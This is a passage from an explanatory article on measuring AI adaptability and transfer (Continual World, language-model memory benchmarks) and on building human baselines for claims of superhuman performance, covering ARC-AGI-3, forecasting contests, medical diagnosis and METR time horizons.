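OpenAI released Procgen in 2019 to measure the generalisation gap in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It consists of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels, so testers can always create new ones. Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on the full range. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those than on new ones, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels in some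 games.

A small gap is impressive only if the scores are high, since an agent that scores 0.1 on every level has no gap. Procgen's test levels also come from the same games as the training levels, so the gap doesn't measure how well an agent would handle a different game.

Atari 100k, which also dates from 2019, measures speed of learning. An agent learns each of 26 old video games from scratch, with 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, per game. Its score on a game is (agent − random play)/(human − random play), where the human is a games tester who had practised for about two hours. If random play earns 100 points, the human 1,100 and the agent 600, the agent scores 50 per cent. The first method, SimPLe, had a median score of about 14 per cent across the games. By 2021, a method called EfficientZero had a median above 100 per cent.

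That result shows that a program can learn many Atari games from as little play as a person. It isn't evidence of transfer, because the agent learned each game separately, while the person already knew what a ladder or a ball is. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues also found in 2021 that scores varied so much between training runs that some reported improvements on Atari 100k could have been luck.

### Forward transfer and forgetting

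The forward transfer formula in the table comes from *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as hammering a nail and closing a window, and then repeats all ten. It trains on each task for a million steps each time. The "from scratch" score comes from a separate robot that learns only the task in question.

When learning is sudden, forward transfer is the fraction of training steps that earlier training saves. Suppose a robot starting from scratch masters a task after 500,000 steps, which gives an AUC of 0.5, and a robot with earlier training masters it after 300,000, which gives 0.7. Earlier training saved 200,000 of the 500,000 steps, so forward transfer is 0.4.

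Forward transfer can't exceed 1, but it can be far below zero. If a robot trained from scratch has an AUC of 0.9 on a task, and earlier training on other tasks lowers it to 0.7, forward transfer is (0.7 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = −2. This one easy task would cancel out five tasks with a forward transfer of 0.4 each, so it helps to look at individual tasks as well as the average.

Forgetting is the success rate on a task just after the robot has trained on it, minus the success rate on that task at the end of the sequence of tasks. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 is a forgetting of 0.3. Some researchers reverse the sign and call the result backward transfer. *CRL-VLA* (2026) uses this measure for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

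Wołczyk and colleagues compared seven methods for learning tasks in sequence with plain fine-tuning, which simply continues training on each new task. These are four of the results:

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC (discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks rely on) | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet (reserves part of the network for each task) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
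| Perfect Memory (keeps training on all past experience) | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning had the best forward transfer but lost nearly all performance on earlier tasks. EWC preserved that performance well but made new tasks harder to learn than they would be from scratch. A single "adaptability" score would hide this trade-off.

Even 0.20 is disappointing, because separate experiments on pairs of tasks suggest that a robot would reach 0.46 if it could start each task from its most useful earlier one. More surprisingly, the second round went worse than the first. Fine-tuning's forward transfer fell from 0.32 to 0.08, even though the robot had already learned all ten tasks once. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the network may have become less able to learn, or that the methods interfered with exploration.

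Forgetting can also reduce forward transfer. When the first of three tasks was good preparation for the third, an unhelpful second task often removed much of the benefit.

### When a familiar task changes

In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme on how agents recover from unexpected changes. Some teams built agents for games such as Monopoly and a version of Angry Birds, while others secretly designed changes to the rules or physics. The testers measured whether an agent noticed the change, how long this took, how often it raised a false alarm, and how its score after the change compared with its normal score before it.

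The programme covered too many games and kinds of change to produce a single summary number. One of its better-documented results is for a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues built an agent that compares its physics model's predictions with what happens. If the two differ too much, the agent searches for a change to the model that would explain the difference, such as stronger gravity. They reported in 2023 that it adapted very quickly to changes of this kind. It would presumably do worse if the change involved something its model could not represent.

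The ratio of an agent's score after a task changes to its score before is hard to interpret if the change makes the task harder for everyone. An agent that drops from 0.8 to 0.6 has a recovery of 75 per cent, but if 0.6 is the best possible score on the new version, it has adapted perfectly. Comparing it with an agent trained only on the new version would be fairer.

### Language-model agents with and without memory

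Agents built on language models mostly learn by keeping notes, code or a record of past work and rereading it later, without changing the model's weights. Learning from material in the model's prompt is called in-context learning. LifelongAgentBench (2025), one of the first benchmarks to test such agents on long sequences of tasks, built its tasks around a fixed list of skills, such as particular database commands.

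A capable model may already have those skills from training. So *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks built around facts that a system can learn only during the test. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, such as "vrf" for verified purchases. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is out of date.

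They run each system twice, with and without memory of earlier questions, and calculate:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

This has the same form as Continual World's formula. A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent.

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, with its entire history in the prompt, had the best average gain over six such tasks, at 25.4 per cent. Special memory software didn't help much. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent with its full history in the prompt, which cost $18.40 per run. It gained only 8.6 per cent with ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, which cost $62.80 per run. The models are from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

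A high gain can also come from a low starting point. Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2 per cent with a notepad, but it still ended up performing only slightly better than GPT-5.4 with no memory.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through a series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use at different sites, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from one problem to the next, and another started fresh each time. The researchers plotted the best score so far against time and compared the areas under the curves, on a scale of 0 to 100.

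| Agent's model | Gain in area under the curve | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Memory made all five agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. Much of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner. Kimi K3 submitted its first one 9.2 minutes sooner with memory. Its copy without memory ended with an average score of 73, so losing 9.2 of 30 minutes could lower that copy's area by up to about 22 points, which is roughly the whole gain from memory. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of an earlier and better first solution, every agent's gain was negative. Reusing old code to start quickly is a form of transfer, but these agents didn't get better at improving a solution once they had one. Most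 of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

It is much harder to tell whether a system is learning without a copy that starts fresh to compare it with. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional assignments, each with five levels that build on one another. An agent must pass a level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failures. The best system, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of assignments.

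A system that learned nothing could produce these numbers, even though they look like evidence of trouble with sustained learning. If it had a 75 per cent chance of passing each level, it would pass the first two levels 56 per cent of the time and all five 24 per cent of the time. On average, it would complete 46 per cent of the levels. The real system may well have learned something, since later levels can be harder, but the completion rate can't show whether it did.

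The benchmark also gives agents a hint and a second try after a failure, which raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. Some of that gain would probably come from a second try without the hint. A better test of learning would compare agents that worked through the earlier levels with agents that start at a later one. The benchmark's software already allows this, because it can supply the files an agent would have produced by that point.

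The order of the tasks matters too. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the same 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two different orders, and the agent with the best average score in one order came last in the other. With only three runs per order, chance may have played a part.

Their own benchmark repeatedly tests an agent on one task, called the probe, and controls which other tasks the agent does in between. To find out which tasks help with which, they showed three language models an example of one task and checked whether this improved their performance on another. An agent takes the probe before any other tasks, again after five helpful tasks, and then repeatedly during 100 more tasks that are either mostly helpful or mostly harmful.

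On programming tasks with a mostly harmful history, HippoRAG-v2, a system that looks up relevant past experience, had the best forward transfer of the eight agents. Its probe scores averaged 7.0 points above its cold start. But it had 16.2 points of forgetting, meaning falls below its score after the five helpful tasks, and only 6.0 points of rises above that score. So those tasks must have raised its score by about 17 points, and later experience lowered it by about 10. An agent that gained 7 points and kept them all would have had the same forward transfer.

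### What "from scratch" means for a pretrained model

Continual World's formula requires a copy of the learner that has never seen the earlier tasks. For a language model, the earlier tasks include everything in its pretraining data, which companies rarely publish. Even with the data, measuring how much a model's experience with chess helps it learn a new board game would require removing the chess data and pretraining the model again, at enormous cost.

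Comparing the model with an untrained network wouldn't help. An untrained network would learn nothing useful from 40 questions about a database, so its AUC would be about 0. The formula would then become (AUC − 0)/(1 − 0), which is the model's own AUC. Two models with an AUC of 0.8 would get the same forward transfer, even if one had been trained on thousands of nearly identical databases and the other on none.

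For this reason, the language-model benchmarks measure only the benefit of experience gained during the test. A low gain can mean that a system learns badly or that pretraining had already taught it most of what the earlier tasks could. Qin and colleagues found that Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 when starting fresh but gained less from memory, which fits the second explanation. Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement, which makes this comparison fairer but doesn't show which explanation is right.

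Designers can make it harder for a model to rely on what it already knows. Qin and colleagues replace the names of well-known datasets with neutral labels so that an agent can't recognise one by name and apply a published solution. However, a model could still recognise the data itself or the general type of problem. The researchers also build artificial datasets from random numbers and their own formulas, which are a stronger safeguard.

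In robotics, a proper control is sometimes feasible. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares three versions of the robot-control model Pi0: one that has had robot training, one that starts from a model trained on images and text, and one that starts from scratch. This separates the effect of robot experience from that of general pretraining. Nobody outside the companies that build the largest language models can make the same comparison for those models.

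### Can anyone measure Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a goal in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They argue that measuring it by how fast it learns avoids an endless checklist of abilities and gives researchers a clear number to improve.

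Measuring how fast a system adapts requires a target level of performance. Suppose system A gets to 80 per cent accuracy in one hour and never improves, while system B needs five hours to get to 95 per cent. A is faster if the target is 75 per cent, but only B can reach 90. Goldfeder and colleagues set no target. They also don't specify whether speed is measured in hours, examples or computation, or what a system is allowed to have learned beforehand. Prior learning matters because a model that had already learned a task in pretraining would need no time to adapt to it.

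The range of tasks is also open. "Any task humans can do" covers even more than the OpenAI definition, which they call impossible to assess, so it too would have to be tested on a sample of tasks. For tasks humans can't do, they require "utility" but leave others to define it, and there is no human score to exceed.

They also consider human baselines mostly irrelevant, but nobody can tell whether a system exceeds humans without one. SAI as written is therefore a research goal rather than a measurement. To measure it, researchers would need to choose a sample of tasks, a human score to beat on each, a starting point and a unit of speed. They could then take the measurements from learning curves like Continual World's.

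### Counting the human tuning a system needs

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), adaptability means not needing people to adjust the system. The people who build and run machine-learning systems choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as how large a step the system takes each time it learns from an error. The book's adaptivity index is:

index = (1 − *h*/*h*_max) × *ρ*

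Here *h* is the average number of settings that people must choose to use the system on a new task, *h*_max is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand, and *ρ* is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's.

A later chapter restates the index as the weighted average, over all settings, of how far the system itself chooses each one to suit the task. The two versions can give very different values. Suppose a system has 50 settings, of which its developers fixed 45 once for all tasks, a user chooses 3 for each new task, and the system chooses the other 2. The specialist needs people to choose all 50, and the system performs 95 per cent as well as the specialist. If *h* counts only the settings the user has to choose, the first index is (1 − 3/50) × 0.95, or about 0.89. With equal weights, the second is 2/50, or 0.04.

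The difference comes from the 45 defaults. Kriuk's definition of adaptive intelligence allows settings that stay the same across tasks, which supports leaving the defaults out of *h*. But later in the book, Kriuk insists that defaults are human decisions and that the first index counts them too. In that case, *h* is 48 and the first index also drops to about 0.04.

The first version also gives a high score to a huge fixed model that handles every task without adjusting to any of them, although Kriuk says such a model isn't adaptive. The second version leaves out performance, so a system that chose all its own settings could get a perfect score even if it chose them badly.

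It is also unclear what counts as one setting, since a written prompt could be one choice or hundreds. Kriuk acknowledges that some settings take much more work than others, that people have to choose the weights, and that software that sets one value automatically often has settings of its own. The book doesn't report the index for any real system. Testers could calculate the first version if they agreed on a list of settings, a rule for defaults and a specialist to compare with, but the result would measure how little tuning a system needs, not how fast it learns.

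A more practical idea in the book is to report performance on new tasks together with the number of examples a system needs and the number of decisions people make for it. A system that reaches 90 per cent accuracy with 1,000 examples and no human help could then be listed beside one that needs 50 examples and a week of an engineer's adjustments, without anyone having to decide which is more adaptable.

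## Human baselines and the claim of superhuman performance

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people, under specified conditions, on the same tasks given to an AI system. Anyone who calls a system "human-level" or "superhuman" is comparing two scores, and an error in the human score distorts the comparison as much as an error in the AI's. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support the claims of superhuman performance based on them.

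### Building a baseline

The choice of whom to recruit for a human baseline depends on the claim. To compare AI with people in general, Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, because real-world tasks often rely on abilities that mature in adulthood and through formal education. Testing a claim that a system reads X-rays better than radiologists requires a sample of radiologists.

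The choice of comparison group can greatly change the result. Suppose 1,000 representative adults take a German reading test, and 100 of them know German. A system that outscores everyone who doesn't know German and half of those who do has beaten 950 people. It is at the 95th percentile of the whole group but only the 50th percentile of people who know German.

The number of people a human baseline needs depends on the statistic. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average is about 4.7 points with 10 people (15/√10) and 1.5 points with 100. Estimating a high percentile takes far more people. In a sample of 100, the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the top one or two scorers, so it can change a lot if one person happens to do unusually well that day.

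People who are paid the same regardless of their score may not try hard. The amount of practice they get should match the claim being tested, because first attempts show how well people cope with something new, while later attempts show how skilled they become. Burnell and colleagues also want people to get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI. If the time limit is tight, a test meant to measure reasoning can end up measuring speed.

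Testers then have to pick a statistic, such as the average, the median, a high percentile or the result of a group. If five people each have a 70 per cent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, independently of each other, their majority vote will be right 84 per cent of the time. An AI that is right 78 per cent of the time is better than each person but worse than the group.

Readers can only judge these choices if the testers publish them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a report should describe who the human participants were, how the testers recruited them, how well they did and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

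*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compares 22 concerns about evaluation with the checklists that two major research conferences give to authors. Both checklists include items on the instructions and pay that participants received, but neither has a specific item for 14 of the 22 concerns.

### How viewing conditions change the human score

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't say how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, but the papers don't give enough detail for readers to judge.

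To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks and cut each to two possible answers. They showed each image either for 80 milliseconds, which is usually too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as the participant wanted. Participants saw the question either before the image or only afterwards. The study had 153 participants in all, including some who took a separate version with more answer options. These are the results for the 100 who did the main test online:

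| Image shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as wanted | Before the image | 81.0% |

The real difference is larger than it looks, because guessing gets half of the two-option questions right on average. If people either know an answer or guess, the share of answers they know is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). On that assumption, they know 34 per cent of the answers in the hardest condition and 62 per cent in the easiest.

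Whether seven of the 20 models counted as "superhuman" also depended on the conditions people were tested under, which most benchmark papers leave out. Thirteen models beat the people who had the least favourable conditions, but only six beat those who had the most favourable.

The number of answer options also affects human accuracy. On 192 questions that originally had more than two options, restoring the original options lowered human accuracy in the easiest condition from 73.6 to 57.8 per cent. Fewer lucky guesses could account for nearly all of that drop. With two options, chance accuracy is 50 per cent, and the formula estimates that people knew 47 per cent of the answers. With the original options, chance accuracy is about 25 per cent, and the estimate is 44 per cent.

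Three of the ten benchmarks had published human scores. For Winoground, which tests whether a caption fits a picture, the published score is 89.5 per cent, close to the 87.5 per cent that Kang and colleagues measured in the easiest condition. For V\*, which asks about tiny details in large images, the published score is 98.95 per cent, but they measured 60.6 per cent, not far above guessing.

The participants couldn't zoom in, and the images were at most 6.7 inches wide, so many of the details were probably too small to see. This also explains some of the models' apparent superiority. For the eleven strongest models, about three quarters of the questions that they got right and most people missed came from three benchmarks that rely heavily on detail, including V\*, although these benchmarks supplied only 30 per cent of all the questions.

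Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time, since models receive the question and image together. For images with fine detail, testers should let people zoom in or state that the screen limited the human score. Even then, Kang and colleagues treat the human score as a standard reference point, not as the best that people can do.

### How 458 people played ARC-AGI-3

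ARC Prize recruited 458 members of the public to play the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. They attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco and earned about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they beat. Each person got one attempt at a game, because ARC Prize wanted to measure learning rather than practised skill. Players received the same information as the models, and nobody told them the study was related to AI.

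The bonus rewarded finishing games, whereas RHAE, the benchmark's score, also depends on using few actions. Participants who wanted to earn as much as possible in 90 minutes had a reason to press buttons quickly and see what happened. People paid to use fewer actions might have set a tougher baseline. But the models are in a similar position, because OpenAI notes that nobody tells them how they will be scored.

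The 458 people were also spread over many games, so the sample for any one game is much smaller. Of the 25 public games, 24 had 10 to 15 players each, and one, lp85, had 54. ARC Prize describes the roughly ten players per game as a "small uncontrolled panel".

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is compatible with OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scored 48 per cent. If three people play the same three games and each beats a different one, together they solve every game, but the average player solves only a third of them.

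The published records show the same pattern. Players beat the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played r11l beat it, while only 2 of 14 beat bp35, yet both games count as solvable by humans. The average RHAE can differ from 42 per cent because players get credit for the levels they complete before getting stuck and lose credit for wasted actions.

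The 100 per cent figure also partly reflects how ARC Prize chose the games. It removed or revised games that were too hard, and its requirement that at least two people beat each game is easy to meet. If each player has a 42 per cent chance of beating a game, at least two out of ten will beat it 96 per cent of the time.

The action-count baseline has a different bias because it leaves out people who got stuck. Only two people finished the last level of bp35. Under ARC Prize's rule for even numbers of players, the slower of the two would set the baseline for that level, which has the most weight in the game.

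ARC Prize's switch from the second-best player to the median also stopped the human baseline from rising with the number of players. The second-best of 54 players is a much tougher standard than the second-best of 10, so the old baseline could become harder for an AI to match simply because more people had played the game.

A score of 100 per cent therefore roughly means that an AI completed every level at least as efficiently as the typical person who finished it. That is far better than the average tester did. The score doesn't show whether the AI was better than the best tester, because ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the baseline.

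### Four meanings of "superhuman"

"Superhuman" can mean better than the median person, better than 99 per cent of people, better than the best person tested, or better than a team. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, set out the best-known scale:

| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
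| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

From Level 2 up, the scale compares systems with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill in question. For example, it compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The scale and Burnell and colleagues' framework both come from Google DeepMind, but the scale's standard is harder to meet because the framework uses a representative sample. The system that took the German test would be at the 95th percentile in that framework but only "Competent" on this scale.

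Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately. A general system is placed at a level if it reaches that level on most mental tasks, so even a "Superhuman" one could be worse than people at some things. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires more breadth, reserving "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks that interest people. This excludes AlphaGo, which excels only at the board game Go. The paper also predicts that the first system to match the median human in general intelligence will already be superhuman at many tasks.

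Level 5 requires a system to outperform everyone, but a test can only compare it with a sample of people. If a system outperforms a share *q* of all people, its chance of beating all *n* people in a random sample is *q*^*n*. A system at the 90th percentile therefore has a 35 per cent chance of beating all of a sample of ten, while a system at the 99.9th percentile has a 37 per cent chance of beating all of a sample of 1,000. The two are about equally likely to beat the best human tested, although the second system is far better.

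The sample size does support the more careful conclusion that a system that beats all 300 people is probably in the top 1 per cent. A system at exactly the 99th percentile would beat 300 randomly chosen people only about 5 per cent of the time. Beating ten people would be much weaker evidence.

The highest score in a sample also owes a lot to luck. Suppose 100 people take a 50-question test, and each has a 70 per cent chance of getting any question right. The highest scorer will typically get about 86 per cent, despite being no better than the others. A system that scores 80 per cent would score below the "best human" even though it is probably better than every person who took the test. The best person is a more useful standard in chess, where the strongest players are known and have played thousands of games.

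*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares AI with teams of experts instead. For each family of tasks, it calculates

margin = average advantage over the experts / standard error of that advantage

where the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences on individual tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A margin of at least 2, for instance, counts as superhuman for that family. The highest level on the scale requires the system to beat the experts in every family.

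This rule guards against lucky wins, but it measures how certain an advantage is, not how large. Suppose a system beats the experts by 1 point on average, and the differences on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the margin is 1/(10/√100) = 1, so the system fails. With 400 tasks, the margin is 2, so the same system passes. Testers who use this rule should also require a minimum advantage in points.

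### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is a good way to test these rules because the answers don't exist until after people and machines have made their predictions, so no model can have memorised them. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of contests between AI bots and professional forecasters it selects. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions in spring 2026, on matters such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

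Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The summer results give a different verdict under each rule:

| Is AI better than … | Result in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| the median professional? | Yes. The best bot outscored six of the ten. |
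| the best professional? | No. Four professionals outscored every bot. |
| a team of professionals? | Unclear. The best bots' team was 0.26 points behind. |

The result leaves it unclear which team is better, and doesn't show that they are equal. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is compatible with either team being around 6 points better than the other. Even so, it looks very unlikely that the professionals have a lead as large as the one in 2025.

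The comparison also has to specify which bots represent AI. A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals, so the near-tie holds only for a team of the best bots. The single best bot also benefits from luck, because it was picked from a large field after the results were known, whereas Metaculus chose its ten professionals in advance.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that anyone can enter. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In August, before the contest ended, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that five AI systems were in the top ten. The leading bot had 661 points and the leading person had 621.

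The winner was superhuman by the rule "better than the best person tested". But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Humans took the top two places in the previous Cup. This Cup's results, in which AI systems took five of the top ten places, including first, are stronger evidence that AI systems are among the best forecasters than that one of them is the best.

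The Cup also shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot based on an older Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, that put it in the top 3 per cent of 1,130 people. Among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it was only in the top 61 per cent. The smaller group is the more meaningful comparison because points add up over the contest, so someone who answered three questions had almost no chance of a high rank.

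ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two were probably level. A reader of the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, had objected that the benchmark compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually better than the typical member's forecast, so a model that matches the crowd is probably better than most individual superforecasters.

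Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says language models haven't equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus' statement that its professionals had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That described the 2025 results well, but the gap in spring 2026 was only 1.25 points. De Neufville, who thinks AI is now close to the best humans, works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

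All these contests use questions that get a clear answer within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on such questions. He considers it unclear how well this carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Doctors and difficult cases

The gap between AI and human performance is much larger in medicine than in forecasting, but the human baseline is harder to interpret. In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which the company announced as "The Path to Medical Superintelligence". They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises in which a doctor or an AI asks questions, orders tests and finally names the disease.

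Microsoft's MAI-DxO system got 80 per cent of the cases right using OpenAI's o3 model, and 85.5 per cent when the researchers set it up for maximum accuracy. The comparison group of 21 experienced doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20 per cent.

The gap is too large to be chance, so the system was much better than these doctors under these conditions. But the doctors were generalists who had to work without colleagues, textbooks, internet searches or AI. In a hospital, they would have looked things up or sent many of these patients to a specialist. MAI-DxO has a language model simulate a panel of doctors who debate the case, so the study compared a team with individuals, the reverse of the complaint about ForecastBench.

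As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, people had collectively solved the cases, while the average doctor in the study solved one in five. The journal had a diagnosis to publish because doctors had eventually found one, with specialists and as many tests as they needed. The result supports a claim to be better than a generalist working alone, but a claim to be better than the best available human care would need a baseline of specialist teams with their usual tools.

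### Testing people together with AI

Doctors will mostly use such systems instead of competing with them, so some researchers want to change what evaluations measure. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that contests between AI and people steer developers towards replacing workers, which could lower wages and increase inequality. Such contests also miss abilities that make an AI a good partner, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn. The paper cites work by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse if people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

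They would measure a team's results, how smoothly the people and the AI work together, and the effects on the people, such as what they learn and how well they judge when to trust the AI. Tests for dangerous abilities already come close to this, because the danger is usually a person using AI to do harm. Testing the AI alone could greatly underestimate that risk.

A team's score needs two baselines, people alone and AI alone, because it can be compared with either:

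uplift = team's score − people's score

synergy = team's score − the higher of the people's score and the AI's score

A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2024, shows why both matter. Fifty doctors worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, and half of the doctors also had GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The uplift was about 2 points, and the synergy was roughly 76 − 90 = −14. Testing only GPT-4 would have been very misleading about how much it helped these doctors, while testing only the doctors who used it would have missed how well it did on its own.

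For this reason, team tests can't replace the usual kind, and Kulveit and colleagues don't want them to. They propose cheap tests of AI alone for routine screening, tests with simulated people during design, and tests with real people for systems close to release. Their broader argument is less certain because, although benchmarks influence what researchers work on, companies would have a financial reason to automate jobs whatever the benchmarks measured.

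The main objection to team tests is their cost. People work with the AI in these tests, so each new model needs new sessions, usually with new people because the earlier participants have already seen the tasks. A conventional baseline is expensive too, but testers can compare every later model with it. ARC Prize's basic payments alone come to about $60,000 for 458 people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared platforms and pools of participants to spread the cost of team tests.

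They also suggest using AI models as stand-ins for people in early tests, but warn that current models probably underrepresent human biases, tiredness and variety. HumanVQA provides evidence for this warning. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each of the four viewing conditions, and the models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 for real people.

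## Comparing people and AI by time and money

Testers can also rate an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, rather than by comparing its score with a person's. They measure each task by how long it takes skilled people, then find the length at which the AI fails about half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls this length the model's time horizon.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

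METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has an answer that software can check. METR (2026) expanded the set in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours.

METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

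P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts at 2-hour tasks, 50 per cent at 8-hour tasks and 20 per cent at 32-hour tasks. These results fit the curve exactly with *h* = 8 hours and *β* = 1. Real results don't fit exactly, so software finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. Tasks from the same family count for less, so four very similar tasks together have only as much influence as two unrelated ones.

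METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts success four times out of five:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

For the model above, this is 8 × 1/4, or 2 hours. A model with the same headline 50 per cent horizon but *β* = 0.5 would have an 80 per cent horizon of 8 × 1/16, or 30 minutes. Someone who needs reliable results would much prefer the first model.

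As METR (2026) explained in a January note, an eight-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they succeed on several times faster than people do. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could easily divide them up.

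The people whom METR times are also new to each project. An eight-hour task is therefore one that takes a freelancer or a new employee eight hours, and someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

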